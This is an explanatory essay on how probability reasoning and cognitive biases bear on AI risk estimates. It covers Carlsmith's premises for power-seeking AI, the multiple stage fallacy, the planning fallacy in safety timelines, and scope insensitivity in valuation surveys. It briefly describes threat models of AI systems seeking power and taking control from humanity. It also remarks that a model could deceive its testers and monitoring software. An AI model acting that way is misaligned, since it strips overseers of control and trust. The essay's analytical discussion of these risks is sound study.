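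### Reassurances with many steps

The same arithmetic applies to claims of safety. Yudkowsky imagined someone who gives five reasons why a technology is safe, when humanity could die out if even one of them were false. If each reason has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 59 per cent.

People tend to overestimate the chance that a whole series of events will go right and to underestimate the chance that at least one will go wrong. The evidence includes a betting experiment that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. Most people preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red, which had a 48 per cent chance of winning, to a bet with a 50 per cent chance. They also preferred the 50 per cent bet to one on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 per cent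 red, which had a 52 per cent chance. Both times, most people preferred the bet they were less likely to win. The differences are small, however, and the experiment doesn't show that people would misjudge a chain of five safety measures by a large amount.

The strength of a reassurance also depends on whether all its steps must hold or only one. Suppose an AI company has five safeguards that fail independently, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the company needs all five to work, the chance that at least one fails is 41 per cent. If any one of them would prevent a disaster, all five would have to fail, and the chance of that is 1 in 100,000. A critic who only counts the steps could therefore mistake backups for steps that must all hold. Real safeguards are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because a model that can deceive the people testing it may also be able to deceive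 the software that monitors it.

Yudkowsky described human extinction as a disjunctive event, meaning that it can happen in several ways. It could come from AI, an engineered virus, some other danger in the book, or something nobody had foreseen. This is a good reason to think that extinction overall is more probable than extinction by AI, but it doesn't support any particular estimate for AI.

### Carlsmith's six premises

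Sceptics often describe the case for an AI catastrophe as a long chain of assumptions. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out such a chain himself in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and gave a probability for each premise. He considered the risk that AI systems with the wrong goals would take power from humanity by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The last two columns show the effect of raising every probability by ten percentage points, up to a limit of 100, or lowering it by ten.

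| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Ten points higher | Ten points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that would seek power but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 30% |
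| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 85% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **13%** | **2%** |

Few people can tell by introspection whether they believe a premise at 65 or 75 per cent, yet changes of that size to the premises make the final probability two and a half times as large. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

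The separate numbers are more useful for finding where people disagree. Someone who is now certain of the first premise but accepts Carlsmith's estimates for the other five should put the overall probability at about 8 per cent. Someone who gives the third premise 80 per cent instead of 40 should double the overall probability, and can ask Carlsmith what evidence justifies the lower figure.

The number of premises is not very informative without their probabilities. Six premises at 99 per cent each would give the conclusion a probability of 94 per cent. Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is some evidence that the number of steps hadn't determined the answer. But he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and he had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

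More broadly, the whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of this type usually turn out wrong. Sceptics make much the same complaint, and he tried to allow for it in his estimates. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Such calculations can come out too low because of what Yudkowsky named the "multiple stage fallacy". Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, quotes Yudkowsky's account. According to that account, people don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened, and they forget that the same outcome could come about in other ways. They also avoid very high probabilities, so adding stages can drive the answer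 down almost without limit.

The usual example is a forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver. In 2015 he divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. But a candidate who survives the first three stages has shown he is stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance at the fourth should be well above half. Trump won the nomination. That result alone proves little, because events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen, but the criticism of the method would be sound even if he had lost.

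An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an argument about AI has four steps, and there is an even chance that controlling AI is easy or hard. If it is easy, each step has a 20 per cent chance of coming true, and if it is hard, each has an 80 per cent chance. Considered separately, every step has a 50 per cent chance, and 0.5⁴ is about 6 per cent. The correct answer is the average of the two cases:

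½ × 0.2⁴ + ½ × 0.8⁴ = about 21 per cent

A forecaster who updated properly would give the four steps probabilities of 50, 68, 76 and 79 per cent, because each step that comes true makes it more likely that control is hard. Multiplying those numbers gives the right answer because each one allows for the steps before it. Carlsmith also made each of his probabilities depend on the earlier premises, so the question is whether he raised the later ones enough.

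Carlsmith's figure doesn't cover every route to catastrophe. He called it a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because some could occur without all his premises being true. For example, a company might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second premise. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. His figure also leaves out people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe.

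Harms applied these criticisms to the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The blogger put the chance that humanity builds superintelligent AI at 90 per cent. He then gave a 30 per cent chance that ordinary training fails to make it safe, 30 per cent that better methods fail too, 40 per cent that nobody shuts it down after a near miss, and 80 per cent that it can defeat humanity. The product is 2.6 per cent. Harms objected that this figure leaves out people misusing AI, although the blogger had separately put that risk at 8 per cent. If the two risks don't overlap, his total is nearly 11 per cent.

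The blogger, who had expected this charge, replied that he had taken the earlier stages into account, and that people also make the opposite mistake when they forget to multiply. The two mistakes come from different ways of estimating. People who judge a whole story by how convincing it sounds may overestimate its probability, as many do with Linda, but people who give each step a cautious number and multiply may underestimate it. The evidence for overestimation includes dozens of experiments, while the case for underestimation rests mostly on arithmetic and examples like Silver's.

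Pessimists can misuse stages too. Harms gave a deliberately bad example, in which humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years and has a 99 per cent chance each time. That makes the chance of extinction 63 per cent, but only because someone chose 99 per cent for years he knew nothing about. Similarly, if engineers must solve 24 problems and have a 95 per cent chance of solving each, multiplying those chances gives a 29 per cent chance of survival. If solving the first few showed that the engineers were good at such problems, the true chance would be higher.

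### Without the psychology

Arguments about detailed AI scenarios depend less on the psychological findings than most arguments about bias do. Even if nobody had ever made a mistake on the Linda problem, a reassurance that needs five things to go right would still need all five, and the full AI 2027 scenario would still be less probable than its ending alone. Without the findings, these arguments would lose the claim that people believe such stories because the details have misled them. Anyone who makes that claim about a particular group needs evidence about how that group formed its view.

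On Carlsmith's original numbers, his first three premises have a 21 per cent chance of all being true. Under the rule, his full argument cannot be more probable than that, however convincing the remaining steps sound. An existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 must be at least as probable as the full argument, so anyone who accepts all six of his original numbers but puts the risk at 1 per cent has made a mistake.

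## The planning fallacy, AI timelines and safety plans

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take despite knowing that similar tasks overran. Kahneman and Tversky named it in 1979. People who rely on a detailed plan often expect to finish too soon because the plan assumes that every step will go right. People worried about AI use the fallacy to argue that researchers will not learn to control powerful systems in time, while sceptics use it to argue that such systems are much further off than their makers claim.

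### The thesis experiment

The best-known evidence comes from Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were finishing their honours theses, and asked them to predict when they would be done. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as badly as possible. On average they predicted 33.9 days, with a best case of 27.4 and a worst case of 48.6, but they took 55.5 days.

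Only 11 of the 37 students finished by the date they predicted, and only 18 by their worst-case date. The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later. However, the often-quoted finding that students took a week longer than their worst-case estimate is weak, since chance could easily produce a gap of that size in so small a group. The predictions were still informative, since students who predicted later dates tended to finish later (a correlation of 0.77).

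In his post *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky describes a follow-up study in which students gave dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 per cent sure of finishing. Only 13, 19 and 45 per cent of them finished by those dates, so more than half missed the date they had been 99 per cent sure of meeting.

The 1994 paper also covers shorter tasks. The last column of the table divides the time taken by the time predicted.

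| Task | Days predicted | Days taken | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.64 |
| School project planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.84 |
| Chore or personal project planned for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.84 |
| School project, after writing down its deadline | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.18 |
| One-hour computer exercise | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.24 |

Buehler and colleagues tested whether the students named early dates to look good. They told some of those in the second and third rows that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results, and this made no difference. However, a reader of *Planning Fallacy* quoted Wikipedia's account of an experiment in which people who predicted anonymously were not overoptimistic. If that result is right, some of the optimism is meant to impress others, and a company's public dates may be more optimistic than its private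 ones.

Writers who cite planning fallacy research often make three claims together: that projects overrun, that they overrun because planners ignore past cases, and that looking at past cases solves the problem. The evidence that looking at past cases solves the problem is weaker than the evidence that projects overrun.

### How often projects overrun

Psychologists do not seem to have published a large direct replication of the thesis experiment. Its support comes from similar studies, many by Roger Buehler and his students. Priming findings failed to replicate in independent laboratories, which is a reason to want evidence from other teams here too. Some other teams have also found that people underestimate how long tasks will take. *The effects of previous misestimation of task duration on estimating future task duration*, by König, Wirz and colleagues, describes a trial run in which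 19 people expected to build a Lego bird of prey in about 17 minutes and took 25.

But people do not always underestimate how long tasks will take. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's review of the research, summarised in their *Time Predictions* (2018), found overestimates as common as underestimates. Small tasks in software development often took less time than expected, while software projects of at least 100 working hours had a median overrun of about 20 per cent. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks that took less than two minutes and underestimate that of longer ones.

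These results conflict less than they seem, because people were predicting different things. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) distinguish the time spent working on a task from the date it is finished, and note that people are more optimistic about the date. A report might take the ten hours its author expected and still be two weeks late because of illness, other work and procrastination. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's review was mainly about working time, while Buehler's students predicted dates. Predictions of the date are the relevant ones for a safety team trying to finish before a dangerous model exists.

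Surveys of the software industry are probably a better guide to the likely delay than student theses. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, found that 60 to 80 per cent of projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule. Average overruns in most surveys were 30 to 40 per cent, well below the 89 per cent that one consultancy had reported. Planning as a team may not help. Jarrett (2005), in *Is your time always running out?*, describes two studies by Buehler and others in which business students made even more optimistic predictions in groups than alone.

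Projects can overrun even if nobody's judgement is biased. Suppose ten builders bid for a job that would take any of them 100 days. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 days. The lowest of the ten will average about 69 days, so a client who always hires the builder with the lowest estimate will see jobs take about 45 per cent longer than promised. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen call this selection bias. It also happens inside companies, because managers are more likely to approve a project that looks quick. It doesn't explain the late theses, since nobody had chosen those students for their optimistic dates.

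### Why planners expect to finish early

Kahneman and Tversky thought planners relied too much on imagining the steps of the task at hand, which psychologists now call the inside view. Taking the outside view means asking how long similar tasks took. Buehler and colleagues tested this by recording students as they thought aloud about when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71 per cent of a student's thoughts were about how the work would go ahead, 7 per cent about past experience and 3 per cent about what might go wrong. This fits the theory, but students who finished on time were not clearly more likely to have mentioned past experience than those who finished late. So few students mentioned past experience that the experiment could hardly have detected a difference.

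In 2005 Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie proposed instead that people do consult the past but remember tasks as shorter than they were. Dale Griffin and Buehler published a critique, and Roy's team replied that faulty memory and the planning fallacy could both exist. Later work gave the memory explanation some support. Roy and Christenfeld (2007) concluded that people underestimate future tasks at least partly because they underestimate past ones. In the three experiments in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008), people predicted more accurately after learning how long a task had really taken them or others.

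Faulty memory can't be the whole explanation, because people who remember being late can still be optimistic. Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, asked 322 people how their past projects had gone. On average, they reported finishing slightly later than predicted, but knowing this did not make them more cautious about their current project.

People may also start from the length of an earlier task and adjust too little, which would make them overestimate a short task after a long one. König and colleagues found signs of a simpler kind of learning in 63 students, who built the Lego bird and coloured in a dinosaur in varying order. Half of them estimated how long the first task had taken before predicting the second, and they underestimated the second task less than the others did, although nobody had told them the correct time and the tasks had little in common. The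 study was small, but it suggests that people can learn from a past mistake if something makes them think about it.

The cause of the planning fallacy matters little for predicting whether a project will be late, but it affects which remedy will work. Asking people to recall past projects will not help much if they recall them wrongly.

### Whether past cases cure it

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to base a forecast on. To use one, a planner finds finished projects of the same kind, records how far each overran, and lengthens the new estimate accordingly. Suppose ten earlier tunnels overran by 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 80 and 200 per cent. A government willing to accept a one-in-five chance of overrunning would add 50 per cent to its estimate for the next tunnel, because eight of the ten overran by no more than that.

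Yudkowsky called the outside view "a fairly reliable way to fix the planning fallacy" when the new project is broadly similar to old ones. The 1994 experiments support a more limited claim, that it can correct the average prediction without making individual predictions more accurate. Some of the students who were given a computer exercise first recalled when they had finished similar work, then described how they might finish this exercise at their usual time. On average they predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. But individual predictions were still wrong by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 in the group without this help, because some students had become too pessimistic and their errors cancelled out those of the optimists. Students who recalled past work without linking it to the new task were still about a day too optimistic.

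The students' predictions would have been less accurate if they had relied entirely on past experience. They remembered usually finishing about 1.3 days before a deadline, so those with a two-week deadline would have predicted about 12.7 days, but they took 9.1. They were right to expect to finish earlier than usual, but they overestimated how much earlier.

Outsiders made the opposite mistake and overestimated how long people would take. When Buehler and colleagues asked other students to predict when particular people would finish the exercise, they predicted 8.5 days on average, but people actually took an average of 6.8. Almost half of these observers mentioned the person's past record, which hardly any of the people doing the exercise had done. An outsider who predicts that a safety team will be late may therefore be less biased towards optimism without being more accurate.

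Other tests of possible cures have had mixed results. Friesdorf tried reference class forecasting on personal projects in four studies with 1,425 people, and it reduced optimism in three. Wiese and colleagues report that breaking a task into steps or thinking about obstacles helped in some studies and not in others. In a 2004 experiment, students became more realistic after listing reasons they might do badly in an exam. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018), a conference poster, failed to replicate this result and called for more replications.

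Governments use the method for roads and railways. Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, notes that the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure*, reports that it notably improved British estimates. However, a larger budget is easier to keep to, so a fall in overruns alone would not show that forecasters had become better at telling expensive projects from cheap ones.

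The larger difficulty for AI is finding a reference class at all. Wiese and colleagues describe situations with an obvious set of comparable projects as "relatively rare". Nobody has yet made an AI system that is both safe and more capable than its makers in every respect. A forecaster could compare that task with securing computer networks, making early nuclear reactors safe, or solving famous problems in mathematics. These comparisons would give very different forecasts, and the forecaster would have to choose among them using the judgement that the method was supposed to replace.

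### Large projects and deliberate understatement

The most famous overruns are in construction. In 1957 planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in 1963 for $7 million, but a smaller version opened in 1973 for $102 million. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large public projects, doubts that honest optimism explains such cases. In ENR's *Misrepresentation drives projects*, he compared technical, economic, psychological and political explanations with his data and concluded that the political ones fitted best. Promoters seemed to "cook" their forecasts to get projects approved. Overruns had stayed high for 70 years, though forecasters who were making honest mistakes and could learn from them would be expected to improve.

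Other researchers dispute this. Forster (2018) reported in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* that Love, an academic critic, accused Flyvbjerg of having "fooled many people" into blaming delusion or deception. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen accept that planners sometimes lie, and cite a survey in which 66 per cent of IT professionals admitted lying about cost or time predictions. But they consider the claim that deception is the main reason for optimistic time predictions poorly documented.

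They also describe 31 large Norwegian road projects, where the measured overrun depended heavily on which estimate was used as the baseline. The average overrun was zero against the budgets set when work began, but 53 per cent against the earlier figures that parliament had used to decide whether to build. Officials may have understated costs until the projects were approved. The earlier figures may also have been rough guesses, and parliament may have been more likely to approve roads whose guesses happened to be low.

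How to read an AI company's dates depends on which explanation is right. If its planners are honest but optimistic, an outsider can lengthen their estimates. If the company chooses its dates for effect, the outsider needs to ask who benefits. A company raising money may gain by saying that human-level AI is close, and a company facing regulation may gain by saying that its safety research is nearly finished. A reference class gives little protection against dates chosen for effect if the company also picks the past cases.

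### Safety plans and hopeful assumptions

Safety research will plausibly run late, but its history is too short to estimate typical delays. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, so the four-year estimate was never tested. Safety schedules therefore have to allow for cancellation, which is rare for student theses.

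Safety plans can also depend on assumptions that researchers adopt because the plan needs them. Raemon (2024), a LessWrong writer, described an informal test of this in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*. Three junior alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, played the puzzle game Baba Is You. Players normally learn its rules by moving things around, but these three had to write out a complete solution before making a move.

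Each of the three researchers decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption about a 70 per cent chance. When it turned out to be false, they each tried a second assumption and then a third, still at about 70 per cent, although one of them went down to 60. All nine predictions failed. If the probabilities had been accurate and the attempts independent, that would happen about once in 40,000 tries. The attempts were not independent, because one misunderstanding of the game could spoil all three of a player's plans, but the researchers should still have lowered their estimates much more after each failure.

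A later group, which included more experienced people and several pessimists, did better. One person solved the level at the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low probability of success. A third gave himself about a 50 per cent chance on each of three attempts and was surprised by every mistake. Three failures in a row at those odds would happen about one time in eight, so his estimates may have been reasonable even though he had not foreseen what would go wrong.

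The exercise had only a handful of players and no comparison group, and Raemon acknowledged that puzzles are more deliberately counterintuitive than research. It also didn't test the planning fallacy as psychologists define it, since nobody predicted how long anything would take. A sceptic could say that it shows how badly people reason about unfamiliar problems, which is equally a reason to distrust elaborate arguments that AI will kill everyone. But the three researchers weren't simply uncertain, since each overrated whichever assumption would make the plan work. That is a reason to examine the assumptions a safety plan depends on, and the same goes for a company's plan for building profitable AI.

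### The record of AI forecasts

People who think AI developers' dates are too early can cite some famous failed predictions. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Yudkowsky once forecast AI by 2025, a prediction he later disowned.

Many recent forecasts have instead underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how AI would perform by June 2022. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems and 57 per cent on a broad multiple-choice exam. The actual scores were 50 and about 68 per cent. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International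 Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

Test scores are not the same as the ability to do a job, and these are memorable cases, not a random sample, but they are enough to rule out routinely lengthening every AI forecast by two-thirds. The planning fallacy does not justify doing so anyway, because it concerns people's predictions about their own work. Most of these forecasters were observers, and the observers in Buehler's experiment also predicted dates that were too late. A company's promise to release a product by June resembles the thesis experiment much more closely than an outsider's forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2030 does.

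Developers can also misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. Since the programmers were still wrong after finishing, their error looks more like the misremembered durations Roy and Christenfeld described than a failure to consider past experience.

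In METR's early 2026 update, by contrast, programmers who returned from the first study seemed to take about 18 per cent less time with AI, though the margin of error included no improvement. METR considered the new figures unreliable, partly because many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helped most, the true gain was larger. Anyone who used the 2025 result to argue that AI would not speed up AI research was relying on a measurement that was out of date within a year.

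### A schedule worked through

Delaying safety research and AI development by the same proportion does not make the safety research late. Suppose a team expects to need two years to make a certain kind of AI safe, and forecasters expect that AI to exist in three years. If both take 1.64 times as long as predicted, as the theses did, the safety work takes 3.3 years and the AI arrives after 4.9 years. The safety work still finishes first, and its lead grows from 1 year to 1.6 years.

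| Safety stretch | Capability stretch | Safety ready | AI arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 1.64 | 3.3 years | 4.9 years | Safety first by 1.6 years |
| 1.64 | 1.00 | 3.3 years | 3.0 years | AI first by 0.3 years |
| 1.20 | 1.00 | 2.4 years | 3.0 years | Safety first by 0.6 years |
| 1.20 | 0.70 | 2.4 years | 2.1 years | AI first by 0.3 years |

The lower safety figure is Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's median for larger software projects. A capability stretch below 1 means that the AI arrives sooner than forecast, as some of the mathematics results did. In general, the safety work is late if:

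safety stretch ÷ capability stretch > 3 ÷ 2

So the argument that safety work will finish too late, after capability work, holds only if safety work is delayed at least 1.5 times as much as capability work. A general human tendency to underestimate how long work takes doesn't produce that difference.

Safety work could also finish too late even if neither schedule is biased. If both schedules are right on average but uncertain, so that about two-thirds of projects take between 0.67 and 1.5 times their estimate, and the two delays are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the safety work will be late about 24 per cent of the time. The chance would be smaller if the same events delayed both, as a shortage of computer chips might. Someone who thinks late safety work could be disastrous may find even a much smaller chance unacceptable, and can argue this without citing psychology.

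### Whether safety work slips more

Steinhardt's forecasts underestimated progress in mathematics and exams but overestimated it in robustness, which is a model's ability to resist inputs designed to fool it. The forecasters expected the best image classifier to get about 70 per cent of such inputs right, and it got 66. Robustness is closer to safety than a mathematics score is, so the result is consistent with the argument. But it is a single test over a single year, and the forecasters missed by only four points.

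Another reason to expect a difference is feedback, which researchers get quickly when they try to improve a model. Raemon argued that researchers working on the hardest parts of alignment get weak feedback or none, and that others get plenty from current models but don't know whether it will apply to much more capable ones. Without good feedback, a team may discover late in a project that it has been solving the wrong problem. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much it delays safety projects.

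The two dates in the example also tend to come from different people. A safety team predicts when it will finish its own work, which is where the planning fallacy applies, while outside forecasters often predict when a new capability will arrive. If the team behaves like Buehler's students and the forecasters behave like his observers, the safety date will be too early and the capability date too late, so the real margin will be smaller than it looks. This difference disappears if an AI company supplies both dates, because it is then predicting its own work in both cases.

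Some safety research can't start until there is a model to study. If the model is a year late, that research will also be a year late, but it will be no further behind model development. AI tools could narrow or widen that gap, depending on whether they help more with safety research or with building the next model.

Deadlines may matter more than any of this. Among the students in the second row of the first table who had a deadline from someone else, 81 per cent met it, although only 39 per cent finished by the date they had predicted. The thesis students, who had no outside deadline, ran weeks late. A safety team with a fixed release date might therefore finish on time even if its own predictions were poor. However, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen note that people often make a time prediction come true by reducing the content or quality of the work, and a shortened safety test could miss a serious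 fault. A company can avoid this by making the release wait for the test result, so that it loses money if the test runs late but doesn't have to shorten the test.

An AI company's own records would be better evidence than any experiment on students. The company could publish the planned and actual completion dates of its past safety projects and models, including any projects it cancelled or cut short. If the safety projects had typically stretched 50% more than the models, the one-year lead in the example would disappear.

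## Scope insensitivity and the value placed on preventing extinction

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to place hardly more value on preventing a harm when the harm is much larger. It was one of the biases in Yudkowsky's chapter. Some writers worried about AI conclude from this bias that the public undervalues preventing human extinction compared with preventing smaller disasters. The best-known evidence for the bias is a survey about birds that was paid for by an oil company.

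### The bird survey

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon expected a claim for damage to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists put a price on such damage by contingent valuation, which uses surveys to ask people how much they would pay for something that nobody sells. Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute, a non-profit, to investigate the method.

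*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which shoppers in Atlanta each read one of three versions of a text about migrating birds that drown each year after landing in uncovered ponds of waste oil. The shoppers then wrote down how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds.

| Birds saved | Described as this share of the population | Average payment | Median payment |
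|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 |

William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. His colleague Kevin Boyle recalled that the team was working "in anticipation of litigation" and chose questions that a judge or jury could follow. Boyle said Exxon had not influenced the choice of topics, although Desvousges remembered Exxon sending its economists a list of ideas it wanted to explore. The result suited Exxon, because a method that gives the same answer for 2,000 birds as for 200,000 is a poor basis for calculating damages. The result also influenced an expert panel advising the American government, which recommended in 1993 that any such survey show that people would pay more to prevent greater damage.

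Exxon's interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but the percentages in the questionnaire may have made the answers more alike. A shopper who read only the percentages would have seen a choice between saving almost none of the bird population and saving 2 per cent of it.

### Scope elasticity

Scope elasticity measures how strongly payments respond to the size of the benefit:

scope elasticity = ln(larger benefit's payment ÷ smaller benefit's payment) ÷ ln(larger benefit ÷ smaller benefit)

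The elasticity of payments with respect to the benefit is 1 if payments rise in proportion to the benefit and 0 if they do not rise at all. In the bird survey, payments rose by a factor of 1.1 while the number of birds rose by a factor of 100, so the elasticity is ln(1.1) ÷ ln(100), or about 0.02.

Yudkowsky also cited a study of chlorinated drinking water by Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell. When the stated risk rose from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the average payment to avoid it rose from $3.78 to $15.23. The risk grew about 600-fold and the payment fourfold, which gives an elasticity of about 0.22. At that elasticity, people would pay about 66 per cent more to prevent a harm ten times as large, compared with only 5 per cent more at the elasticity from the bird survey.

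The water figures are hard to reconcile. If each amount was a yearly payment for one person's safety, people valued a life at about $945,000 when the risk was small and about $6,300 when it was large. Tight budgets probably don't explain the difference, since most people who can spend $4 to avoid a tiny risk could spend more than $15 to avoid one 600 times greater. But the comparison doesn't show which payment was mistaken. People may have offered too little to avoid the large risk, or they may have offered too much to avoid the small one because they had no idea how small 0.004 in 1,000 is.

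### Carson's reply

Carson defended the survey method in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). He also had a stake in the dispute, because Alaska had paid for his team's survey, which estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid another spill like the Exxon Valdez, according to Carson (2012).

Carson listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups gave significantly different values to benefits of different sizes. Critics had written as if almost nobody except Exxon's economists and Kahneman had run such tests. In 19 of the studies, much of the value came from knowing that something existed, as with the birds. The topics ranged from the extinction of sea turtles in North Carolina to deaths in car accidents. Carson found only a handful of studies without a clear effect, and he attributed this to small samples, unclear questions, and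 hurried interviews by telephone or in shopping malls.

Carson also corrected a popular example. Kahneman had reported that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than those in one small region, and Yudkowsky's chapter repeats this. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found that people would pay about 50 per cent more for all the lakes. That is more than a slight difference, though it could still be too small.

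In Yudkowsky's other example, residents of four western states would pay only 28 per cent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas there than to protect one. Carson cited a survey, also sponsored by Exxon, in which people would pay about $29 to protect a single area and $79 to protect all 57. The single area held about a tenth of the land, so the elasticity was about 0.44.

Some of Carson's other evidence is weaker. He accepted that the original bird survey probably counted against him, but he reanalysed a smaller study in which 87 people thought aloud while answering the same questionnaire. The median payment rose from $25 to $30 to $50 as the number of birds saved increased 100-fold. The original researchers had found no significant effect. Carson found one by testing for a steady rise, but he chose this test after the data were collected. His list may also be incomplete because of publication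 bias.

*Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, a LessWrong post, cites Carson's 1997 paper as evidence that people are insensitive to scope, although he argued the opposite. The post's conclusion is more careful. It says that without rigorous analysis people may overestimate or underestimate the risks of an AI system beyond human control, and that underestimating them is more dangerous.

### How much sensitivity is enough

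Carson showed that people in many surveys are at least somewhat sensitive to scope, but his critics can accept this and still say that people are not sensitive enough. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) describes the disagreement over how much sensitivity is enough. Some economists accept any elasticity reliably above zero, while others have suggested a minimum of 0.2 or 0.5. The government's panel asked only that answers not be "implausibly unresponsive", which leaves the threshold to judgement.

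Lopes and Kipperberg analysed a survey of 1,400 Norwegians about oil spills around the Lofoten islands. Each person considered a small, medium, large or very large spill and said whether they would accept a particular yearly tax increase to prevent it. The estimated payments rose with the size of the spill, from 1,086 kroner to 1,418, 1,639 and 1,869, but the only clear statistical difference was between the smallest and largest spills. The elasticity between those two was 0.27.

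That elasticity depended heavily on the analysis. It fell to 0.08 under a method that made fewer assumptions about how payments were distributed, and rose to 0.41 when the researchers accounted for how likely people thought the spill was. The researchers had also excluded about a quarter of the respondents, some of them because they gave only reasons unrelated to the spill. Including them lowered the elasticity.

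It isn't comparable with the 0.22 for water either, because Lopes and Kipperberg divided each change by the average of the two values instead of taking logarithms. Their formula gives about 0.05 for the bird survey and 0.60 for the water study. Their published figures suggest that the largest spill soiled at least 50 times as much coast as the smallest, in which case the logarithmic elasticity would be about 0.14 or less. Whether a survey passes a threshold of 0.2 can therefore depend on the formula used.

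### Reasonable grounds for a flat answer

Few people would call an elasticity of 1 sensible in the bird survey. Someone who offered $80 for 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 for 200,000 and $800,000 for 20 million. If a family can spare $100 a year for wildlife after rent and food, its answers will level off at $100 however many birds are at stake.

Each additional unit may also bring less benefit than the one before. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a study of giant pandas in which people would pay $0.72 a hectare for the first five hectares of habitat but almost nothing for another hectare once there were 200. That makes sense if a small reserve is enough to keep the pandas alive. The same reasoning fits the birds less well, because the last bird to drown suffers as much as the first.

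People may also doubt that a large programme will work. In one of Carson's examples, Kentucky residents valued saving all the state's horse farms less than saving 75 per cent of them, probably because they didn't believe anyone could save them all. The same doubt could affect answers about AI. Someone who would pay $50 to help prevent a cyberattack and $50 to help prevent extinction may think that extinction is far worse but that the money is much less likely to prevent it.

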